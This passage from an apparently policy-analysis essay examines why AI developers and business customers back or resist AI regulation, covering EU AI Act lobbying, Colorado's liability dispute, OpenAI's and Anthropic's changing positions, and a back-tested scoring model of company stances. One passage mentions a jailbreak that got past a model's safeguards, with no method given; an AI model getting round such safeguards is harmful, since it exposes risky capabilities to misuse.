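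Companies that bought materials from heavy emitters were much more likely than others to join the opposition, and so were companies that sold to heavy emitters. A maker of concrete pipes may emit little carbon itself, but it pays more if a carbon tax raises the price of cement. A company that mines silica for the concrete industry loses sales if its customers produce less. These are correlations, and some suppliers may have joined because an important customer asked them to.

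AI safety rules should have a weaker effect of this kind because an audit, unlike a carbon tax, is mostly a fixed cost. Rules that limit what businesses may do with AI, or that require paperwork from them, are more likely to provoke them.

### Europe: makers and users each point at the other

While the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google and Microsoft asked it to regulate their customers instead of themselves. Legislators had to decide who would be responsible when a company used a general-purpose model for something sensitive, such as hiring. Google argued that regulation should apply further down the value chain, according to the Future of Life Institute. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had also lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes.

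In November 2023, by contrast, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called for binding duties on the makers of the underlying models, since a small company building on someone else's model can't examine how the maker trained it.

Large industrial companies disagreed with the small ones. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken, signed an open letter warning that the draft Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. They objected particularly to the burden on developers of general-purpose models, though few of their companies developed such models. They may have feared that developers would leave Europe or release their best models elsewhere first. Siemens also sells software and machinery containing AI, so it would probably have had a maker's duties as well as a user's. In July 2025 its chief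 executive and the head of the software company SAP called for a fundamental revision of the Act.

The final Act imposes duties on both model makers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay implementation of the Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

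Surveys suggest that many European businesses find the rules confusing. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, surveyed 604 companies in 2025, and about half called legal uncertainty an obstacle to using AI. Amazon's cloud unit commissioned a survey of businesses across Europe the same year, and about two-thirds had difficulty understanding their responsibilities under the Act. Both sponsors sell technology or represent companies that do. Businesses that find the rules confusing may also want clearer rules as much as fewer rules.

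### Colorado: two years of argument over liability

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad US state law on AI discrimination. It required developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to assess the risk of discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly and asked for changes before it took effect. An attempt to amend it in spring 2025 failed, partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who was responsible for how a model is used, according to the lawyer David Stauss (IAPP, 2025).

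That August, legislators tried again in a special session. Their main proposal would have made developers and deployers "jointly and severally" liable if a system discriminated while a deployer was using it as designed, according to Governing's *Inside the Controversy Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025). Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any responsible party. Suppose an employer was 80% to blame for $1 million of harm and its software supplier 20%. If the employer went bankrupt, the supplier would owe the whole $1 million instead of $200,000. Rich suppliers have the most to lose from this rule, for the reasons in Shavell's model.

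The sponsors announced a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it collapsed by Monday. Senator Robert Rodriguez said business, consumer groups, labour and educators had come together but "big tech" objected to the liability (The Colorado Sun, 2025). His co-sponsor, Brianna Titone, told Governing that smaller technology companies were open to some liability for faulty products, while larger ones ruled it out. She said state law already held deployers responsible for discrimination, which gave the large developers little reason to compromise.

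Both sponsors were explaining why their bill had failed, and businesses were less united than Rodriguez suggested. Loren Furman, who leads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, thanked him for postponing the law instead of "pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process". The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Workday, said the deal "fell short", according to the Alamosa Citizen (2025).

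Polis then convened a private working group, an idea that came from the Colorado Chamber, according to Kiowa County Press' *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. In March 2026 its members, who included businesses, unions and consumer advocates, agreed unanimously on a plan that divided liability according to fault. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that Furman was particularly pleased with this solution and with the ban on new private lawsuits. (The Colorado Chamber runs this news site.)

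Legislators turned the plan into a bill, SB 26-189, and nobody testified against it at its first hearing. Hospitals, educators and other likely deployers called it more workable than the 2024 law, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). Developers and deployers had settled their dispute partly by cutting both sides' duties, and the new bill dropped the risk assessments. The state's AFL-CIO union federation complained that this left workers with less protection.

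### How the new Colorado law divides the burden

Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) in May 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The table shows how the bill divides the main duties.

| Developer must give deployers | Deployer must give the people affected |
|---|---|
| The system's intended uses and known limitations | Notice that it uses AI in the decision |
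| Categories of training data, as far as it knows them | An explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Instructions for use and human review | A chance to correct inaccurate data |
| Notice of important updates | Human review, where commercially reasonable |

A deployer must identify the system and its data sources on request, but only as far as the developer has supplied that information. An employer therefore doesn't have to explain something that only its supplier knows.

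In discrimination cases, developers are generally not liable if a customer used the system in a way the developer did not intend or document. But Colorado's act voids contract clauses that shift liability for a developer's own discrimination to customers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Small employers benefit most from this ban because they could not have negotiated such clauses away, although developers can still raise their prices.

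Makers of general-purpose chatbots can also limit their duties. The act does not cover a chatbot if its terms of use forbid using it for important decisions about people and nobody markets, configures or intends it for that purpose. An employer that ignored those terms and set up the chatbot to rank job applicants would probably have to meet the deployer's duties without the documents that a specialist supplier would have to provide.

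The dispute over who knows what returned in October 2026, when the state attorney general published draft rules that would require deployers to name their data sources and would presume that they know where their suppliers got their data. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses with many suppliers might be unable to trace every source. He asked the state to drop the presumption and accept categories of sources instead of names. He did not propose making suppliers disclose more. That would also have helped deployers, but it would have burdened other members of the Chamber.

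### Microsoft, Workday and the California bill

In 2024 the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination and barred them from using tools that failed. Microsoft and Workday supported it. Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen applicants, so it supplies employers even when it builds on another company's model.

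Bauer-Kahan said the bill would help the industry by building trust in AI. The Washington Examiner's *Please stop being surprised when businesses say 'Regulate me'* replied that companies sometimes want regulation to price out smaller competitors. Both motives could apply to Workday, which could spread the cost of an assessment over thousands of customers. Workday also had a legal reason to want a recognised standard. A job applicant had sued it in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated, and in July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

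Microsoft's support for AB 2930 fits its position in Europe. The bill regulated tools used for important decisions, whatever model they ran on, but did not otherwise regulate general-purpose models. It also divided compliance work between the tools' makers and users without the joint liability that the Business Software Alliance later opposed in Colorado.

Workday changed its position on the bill from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of changes to the text, according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*. Bauer-Kahan shelved the bill at the end of August 2024, after amendments narrowed it to employment.

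### When deployers take sides

Deployers are most likely to support a rule that requires suppliers to share information and keeps deployers' own duties manageable. Colorado's hospitals and educators got both in 2026. The response to the draft rules shows that this support may not last if regulators later add duties that deployers can meet only with their suppliers' help.

Businesses that deploy AI tend to join the opponents of regulation when they expect to pay much of the cost or lose access to something they need. Developers then gain allies who are more popular than they are, as the banks did in 2010. But the alliance is weakest on liability, because the customer may have to pay any damages the developer avoids.

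Most businesses that deploy AI have little reason to join a dispute over a rule that applies only to frontier developers and costs each customer almost nothing. No individual bank, hospital group or retailer played a prominent part in the disputes over California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois audit law. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, but the Chamber represents technology companies as well as their customers. Such a group can more easily ask for lighter duties for everyone than ask to shift duties from one member to another, so its letters are weak evidence of what buyers alone would want.

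The power to block models could bring deployers into these disputes, because a business that has built its products on one model can't replace it quickly. It would have reason to seek advance notice or time to switch, even if it didn't object to the safety tests.

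## Do beliefs, employees or government pressure explain what commercial interest does not?

Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the disagreements between Anthropic and OpenAI. They sell similar products to similar customers, yet they took different positions on the Illinois liability shield, the Massachusetts evaluators and whether a government should be able to block a model. Commercial interest also poorly explains why OpenAI has changed its position on regulation several times since 2023, more often than the nature of its business has changed. The founders' beliefs, pressure from employees and fear of the government might each explain what commercial interest does not.

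### Beliefs, and what acting on them has cost

The chief executives' stated beliefs about the danger are too similar to explain much. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk often warns of existential risk too. Yet *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that his company, xAI, complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions only in general terms.

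The companies' staff may differ more. Jacob Coxon researched model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Coxon could compare the two companies from experience, but this is only one person's account, and he wrote it to explain why he quit.

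Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, publicly agreed with Coxon that staff believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a similar figure, 10%, when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI. So Anthropic's staff may differ from the rest of the field more over what a company should do about a catastrophe than over how likely one is.

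A company's stated belief is more credible when acting on it could hurt its business. Anthropic finished a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after ChatGPT, and has said it feared starting a race. Few people had heard of the company then, so holding back would have brought it little publicity, though the model may also have needed more work. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. The refusal shows that Anthropic would risk government business for a principle, but the principle was to limit the government's use of AI, not to accept regulation.

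Around the same time, in February 2026, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it promises to take as its models improve. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had taken back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models and now promised restraint only if it was in the lead. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

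Anthropic's defence was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. A company that only wanted to keep growing could make the same argument as a sincerely worried one. But a worried company that thinks it can't safely slow down alone has a strong reason to want a rule that slows everyone, which would explain why Anthropic asked for more binding regulation a few months after loosening its own promises.

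Amodei gives a similar account of his changing views on regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and that Anthropic asked only for transparency because detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. By 2026, he thought Mythos's hacking abilities had resolved that uncertainty. He slightly flatters the company by listing New York's RAISE Act among the laws it helped to pass, although Anthropic took no formal position on the original, stricter bill.

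### Corporate structure

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their legal form can't explain why they disagree. Each also has a body meant to protect its mission from investors. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. A post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* calls Anthropic's arrangements weak, opaque and open to investors' influence.

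In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. The board had full legal authority over the company but could not use it against the staff and investors together. Anthropic's trust has never faced a comparable public conflict, so outsiders can't tell whether it would do better.

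### OpenAI's changes of position

| Date | What OpenAI or Altman asked for | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A federal agency to license powerful models | No such bill was close to passing |
| August 2024 | Rejection of SB 1047, in favour of federal rules | California was about to pass a strict bill |
| March 2025 | A voluntary federal framework that would preempt state laws | A deregulatory White House and more than 700 state bills |
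| December 2025 to May 2026 | Support for RAISE as amended, then for the Illinois audits | States were copying California's law |
| June 2, 2026 | Compulsory federal testing, with no power to block a release | Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos |
| August 2026 | A stronger SB 53, but no Massachusetts evaluators | A month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack |

Altman's call for licensing in 2023 is weak evidence of conviction. It came early, when OpenAI had little reason to hedge, but the company gave up nothing by asking for licences in general terms. In July 2024 Altman wrote an article in *The Washington Post* about infrastructure, cybersecurity and competition with China. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* interpreted it as suggesting that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The next month OpenAI opposed the first strict AI safety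 bill that had a real chance of becoming law.

OpenAI's requests to Washington since then have shifted with what officials were likely to accept. The company had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two before it asked the new Trump administration for a narrow, voluntary framework (Fortune, 2025). After Mythos, according to Bullock, senior officials talked about requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. OpenAI then proposed mandatory testing, which was stricter than its 2025 proposal but milder than an approval requirement. This looks like what Meckling calls hedging.

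OpenAI's June blueprint is more demanding than its earlier proposals. The most capable models would have to undergo a federal evaluation before release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Outside assessors certified by the government would also examine developers periodically, including their progress toward AI that improves itself. But if the federal testing centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. These proposals suggest that OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts evaluators more because of who would set the requirements and how often evaluations would happen than because of outside technical scrutiny.

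State laws probably had the most influence on OpenAI's support for audits. Under a strategy the company calls "reverse federalism," states would pass matching laws, and Congress would then adopt them nationally and block stricter state versions. OpenAI didn't have this reason to support moderate state laws when California was acting alone.

Public opinion seems to have mattered most on liability. In April OpenAI backed the Illinois liability shield, but the June blueprint said liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors". Little had changed by then except the public reaction. General public support for regulation explains less about timing. Fortune (2026) reported in May that much of Trump's political movement favoured regulating AI, yet he had just shelved a testing order after technology billionaires lobbied him.

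The Hugging Face hack clearly affected one request, OpenAI's August proposal to extend California's law to models still in testing. But that same week OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts legislators to oppose the evaluators, so the hack had not made it more willing to accept outside checks in general.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

The Trump administration had promised to leave AI largely alone. In May 2026, according to Lawfare, it invited the heads of the large developers to watch the president sign an order creating a voluntary testing programme, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He issued a version of the order on June 2.

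On June 10, Amodei published his essay asking for a legal power to block dangerous models. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive suspending access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that it had 90 minutes to do so.

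Despite its stake in Anthropic, Amazon had warned officials about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards that might expose the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

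The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, OpenAI had agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the export controls might have been avoidable if industry and government had already agreed on how to judge the severity of a jailbreak.

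Some critics blamed Amodei for the order. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, called it the result of Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. If LeCun was right, Anthropic's warnings had cost it 18 days of sales of its best models. A company that used such warnings only as marketing would have had reason to tone them down, but Anthropic repeated the same day that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is some of the best evidence that the company believed what it said, though the draft bill its lobbyists circulated that autumn would have made the government go to court before blocking a release.

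The order did not cause the leading labs to support regulation. OpenAI published its blueprint ten days earlier. In February, Altman had asked for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026). Even Anthropic's demand for a fair process was not new, since Amodei had already asked in his essay for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

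The order had a clearer effect on executives who had wanted no regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two weeks later, people at frontier companies were telling *Politico* that the administration's improvised controls did more damage than anything President Biden had proposed. In 2024 they had compared Biden's rules with no rules, but now the alternative to a written law was a phone call from an official. Lehane's July statement for OpenAI added a similar complaint about an "undefined federal process" to the company's usual one about a patchwork of state laws.

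### What the three chief executives asked for

Altman published his proposal in the *Financial Times* on July 1 and Hassabis followed on July 14, so the heads of the three leading labs had all asked for outside oversight within five weeks. Altman wrote that an international forum could protect against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", but did not specify its powers. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) called enforcement the open question, because inspectors can't see inside a training run as easily as they can examine an aircraft.

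Hassabis made a more specific proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would give their models to a standards body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the US. The body would choose which models to cover by their scores on ability tests, regardless of how much computing power went into them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

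Satya Nadella of Microsoft and his head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the plan, according to Fortune (2026). Musk praised it too. The scheme starts as voluntary, so this wide support doesn't show that these companies would accept its compulsory stage. Google itself opposed the Massachusetts evaluators less than two months after the essay, so, like OpenAI, it was more willing to accept outside testing under a national body than under state law.

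Personal contact may also have brought the companies' positions closer. Political scientists who followed nearly all listed US companies over several decades found that support for climate action spread through shared board members. A company was about one percentage point more likely to join a coalition favouring climate action if it shared a director with a company that had joined one the year before. The pattern also held when two companies were linked only through directors who sat together on a third company's board, so it probably wasn't just the result of companies choosing like-minded directors. The researchers studied social ties because compliance costs change too slowly to explain sudden changes of position, and OpenAI's change is hard to explain by costs for the same reason.

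US antitrust law generally bars direct competitors from sharing directors, so AI companies would have to influence one another through other channels, and they have several. Amodei and other Anthropic founders came from OpenAI, and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. In June, executives from the three leading labs discussed common standards with world leaders at the G7 summit in France. But the government had just restricted frontier models, which could have made the three labs' positions converge without any of them persuading the others.

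### Employees

For years, employees have been asking for more oversight. The Hill reported that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns publicly. In 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to support Anthropic's limits on military use. According to TechRadar, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused.

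The largest petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later counted 1,324. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

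The petition is poor evidence that staff changed their employers' policies, because management also supported it. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and that Anthropic had called in early June for a coordinated pause mechanism. The signatories wrote that competition was too intense for any one lab to slow down alone.

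Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the petition. But Altman said the hack had forced OpenAI's pause, and he was describing the pause within about a day of the petition's release. The pause was also short. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Resignations have had no clearer effect. Coxon's resignation drew public support from Hubinger and from Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anthropic did not change its policy on regulation in response. If Marks is right, the company's leaders already believed AI was dangerous, and their staff disagreed with them about whether to keep building it.

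Employees may still influence a company through hiring. Frontier labs compete for a small number of researchers, and a lab that recruited people on its reputation for safety would risk losing them if it campaigned against every safety rule. That would give the lab a commercial reason to heed its staff's beliefs, and would help explain why Anthropic takes stronger positions than OpenAI. The strongest employee action so far, the 2023 revolt that restored Altman, served commercial interests, and the later petitions had much less effect.

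### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI developed faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026).

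The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reports that the organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic argued at the time that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. It can also point out that it has asked governments for a way to slow all developers at once.

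Both sides agree that Anthropic is building what it warns about. Hubinger had conceded in September that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe and wasn't clearly on track to find one. They disagree about whether a company that believes this should keep building it, and Anthropic's support for regulation can't settle that question.

### Observations that would separate belief from interest

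Anthropic has been at or near the frontier throughout 2026, the year it asked for its strictest rules. If it fell behind and its rivals could pass evaluations more cheaply, it would lose enthusiasm for strict rules if it were motivated by profit, but keep asking for them if it were motivated by belief.

Another test would be whether a company supports a rule that mainly burdens itself. Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, told Axios that regulators should assess the most capable model inside each company every quarter or so, whether or not the company plans to release it. The developer with the most powerful unreleased model would have the most to lose, so its support would be hard to explain as an attempt to burden competitors.

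A change of chief executive at either company would help separate the effect of the leader's beliefs from that of the company's interests. If the company's policy changed within months while its products, costs and investors stayed the same, the leader's beliefs probably mattered.

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence of a company's motives. The Philip Morris archive contains executives' messages to one another from when they were asking Congress for regulation, and lawsuits against AI companies could uncover similar records. Records of launches a company secretly delayed would be especially useful, because it couldn't have delayed them to improve its reputation. Records showing that executives calculated how a rule would affect competitors before deciding to endorse it would be equally strong evidence of commercial interest.

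## How well do these factors predict positions on the next rule?

Market position, computing power and exposure to lawsuits each help explain some past decisions, but using them to predict which side a company will take is harder. The scoring procedure below is the author's own, not a published model. The author chose the scores after the companies had taken their positions, so a good result in this back-test proves little.

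### The scoring procedure

Each company gets four scores, which stay the same for every rule:

- **Compliance advantage:** +1 if the company has unusually large safety and legal teams for this work, −1 if it clearly has less capacity than its rivals, and 0 otherwise.
- **Open release:** −1 if it publishes the weights of many of its models, and 0 otherwise.
- **Compute ownership:** −1 if it mainly uses its own data centres, because a delayed release could leave its chips idle, and 0 otherwise.
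- **Liability exposure:** −1 if hundreds of millions of consumers use its chatbot, and 0 otherwise.

The fifth score depends only on the rule, so it is the same for every company. It is +1 if companies that rejected the rule would face something harder, 0 if little would change for them, and −1 if a milder rule was a realistic substitute.

A total of zero or more predicts that the company will accept the rule by supporting or signing it. A negative total predicts that it will resist, which includes taking an "oppose unless amended" position or refusing to sign.

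| Company | Compliance advantage | Open release | Compute ownership | Liability exposure | Company total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OpenAI | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Google | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| xAI | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Mistral | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Meta | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

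Some of these scores are debatable. xAI gets −1 for compliance because of its "barebones" safety framework, and Mistral gets −1 because it is much smaller than the others. Mistral also counts as a renter of compute, although it has been building its own capacity.

The EU code of practice scores +1 because a company that refused to sign still had to satisfy the AI Act another way. SB 53 scores 0 because California would probably have had no frontier-AI law without it. The Massachusetts evaluators score −1 because Illinois had already passed a milder law that OpenAI was urging other states to copy.

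### Predictions and results

The table shows each prediction and whether it was right.

| Company | SB 53 | EU code | Massachusetts evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accept: right | Accept: right | Accept: right |
| OpenAI | Accept: **wrong** | Accept: right | Resist: right |
| Google | Resist: silent | Accept: right | Resist: right |
| Microsoft | Resist: silent | Accept: right | Resist: silent |
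| Amazon | Resist: silent | Accept: right | Resist: silent |
| xAI | Resist: silent | Resist: **wrong** | Resist: silent |
| Mistral | Resist: silent | Resist: **wrong** | Resist: silent |
| Meta | Resist: silent | Resist: right | Resist: silent |

Companies took a public side in 13 of the 24 cases, and the procedure was right in ten of them.

OpenAI's total for SB 53 was zero, so the procedure only just predicted that the company would accept the bill. OpenAI was then asking Washington for a voluntary federal framework that would override state laws. If that framework counts as a realistic milder substitute, SB 53 scores −1 and the procedure predicts both OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions correctly. The prediction is easy to fix in this way, which is a good reason to distrust back-tests.

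Mistral signed the code even though it publishes model weights and had just asked for a delay to parts of the AI Act. It is based in the EU and has more to lose there than an American company, but none of the five scores measures that. The prediction for xAI counts as wrong because the company signed the safety chapter, but it would be right if rejecting the other two chapters counted as resistance.

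The procedure cannot predict silence. It predicted resistance in all 11 cases where the company took no public side. Associations with ties to some of these companies did object, but their objections don't show what each member wanted. If silence counted as a separate outcome, the procedure would be right in 10 of 24 cases, one fewer than if it had predicted silence every time.

### Comparison with simpler methods

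One simple way to predict a company's position is to assume that it will resist every rule. Another is to assume that it will repeat its last public position on a safety rule for frontier models. For the EU code, that last position is usually the one it took on SB 1047, with Anthropic's cautious letter about that bill counted as acceptance. Microsoft and Amazon had no clear earlier position, so the second method fails to predict either company's position.

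| Method | SB 53 (2 cases) | EU code (8) | Massachusetts (3) | Total (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring procedure | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Every company resists | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Each repeats its last position | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Every company accepts | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

The procedure easily beats the first two simple methods, but it gets only one more case right than assuming that every company accepts. Most of the cases come from the EU code, and seven of the eight companies signed at least its safety chapter.

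The second method also improves if it compares state bills only with earlier state bills. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 then correctly predicts its opposition to SB 53, and Google's resistance to SB 1047 predicts its resistance in Massachusetts. With these two, the method is right in seven of the 11 cases where it makes a prediction. The scoring procedure is right in eight of the same 11.

Removing one factor at a time shows how little most of them contribute.

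| Factor removed | Correct predictions out of 13 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Compliance advantage | 11 |
| Open release | 11 |
| Compute ownership | 11 |
| Liability exposure | 9 |
| Stricter or milder alternative | 6 |

A difference of one case means nothing in a sample this small. But removing a strong predictor shouldn't improve the result, and for three of the five factors it does. There is a stronger case for keeping compliance advantage than its number alone would indicate, because without it the procedure wrongly predicts that Anthropic would resist the Massachusetts evaluators.

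The likely alternative to a rule is the factor that matters most. Without it, the procedure would treat signing a code under an existing law the same as supporting a new state requirement. A forecaster should therefore ask what companies expect to happen if a bill fails before studying the companies. This finding depends heavily on the EU code, since the +1 for that rule accounts for three of the four predictions the factor gets right.

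### What the back-test cannot show

Someone guessing by coin toss would get ten or more of the 13 cases right about 5% of the time if the cases were independent, but they aren't. Companies made the eight decisions on the EU code within a few weeks, in response to the same text and the same regulator, and each company could see what the others were doing. Because the 13 cases come from only three rules, they are closer to three observations than to 13.

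The factors also come from studying these same companies, so any procedure built from them should fit the companies' behaviour fairly well. The same history also suggests a shorter rule for the two state measures, which is that Anthropic supports them and every other company that comments resists them. That rule gets all five cases right, but it gives no reason to expect the same pattern next time.

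Another weakness of adding up fixed scores is that it ranks the companies in the same order for every rule. Anthropic always scores higher than OpenAI, so the procedure cannot predict that OpenAI will accept a measure that Anthropic resists, as happened in April 2026 with the Illinois liability shield. A better model would let the effect of each trait depend on what the rule requires, but it would need many more cases.

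Positions also depend on a bill's wording. OpenAI was willing to accept an Illinois-style audit in Massachusetts but not an evaluation every four months, though a newspaper could call both "independent review". Even a company's own draft can be a poor guide to its next position. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic promised changes to its draft federal bill within four days of its publication. A useful forecast has to specify the bill's duties, penalties and any preemption of state law.

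### What larger datasets show

Researchers have more data on how businesses as a group view AI regulation than on how individual developers differ. In 2020, before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission asked companies and other organisations how important they considered mandatory requirements such as record-keeping and human oversight. Political scientists analysed 505 responses from organisations in the EU. On a scale from 1 to 5, they estimated an average importance rating of 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations.

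Businesses wanted less demanding rules than the other groups, but their average scores, 4.06 for technology companies and 4.22 for other businesses, are far from general opposition. The difference between those two averages was not statistically significant. The gap between businesses and other organisations was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. A business would score about 4.4 in a country with the weakest AI sector and about 4.1 in one with the strongest.

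The companies gave these answers two years before ChatGPT was released, and ticking a box didn't commit them to anything. Google and Microsoft later lobbied to move duties under the Act from themselves to their customers, which doesn't contradict telling the Commission that the duties were important. The survey suggests that companies accept regulation in principle, but it doesn't show which of them will accept a particular duty.

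Comments on proposed US rules might be a better source, because companies write them in response to a specific government request. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests related to AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared the results with their own hand annotations.

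Tran and colleagues found that business commenters cited less evidence than others in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments, although they may supply it in private meetings. The study measured the evidence in the comments, not which side commenters took, so its results can't test the scoring procedure.

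Lobbying data have the same gap. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases. Despite its spending in Washington, Microsoft took no public side on any of the state measures.

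According to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen found that one in four lobbyists worked on AI. The true share is probably higher, because many filings describe AI work with related phrases such as "energy infrastructure".

The best model for future work is Macedoni and Weinberger's classification of lobbying reports outside AI. Researchers could classify AI companies' letters and comments the same way, recording which version of the bill each one addressed. They would still have few frontier developers to compare, but they could include the many suppliers and deployers that also lobby, and choose their predictors before looking at the positions.

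### Forecasts for two federal rules

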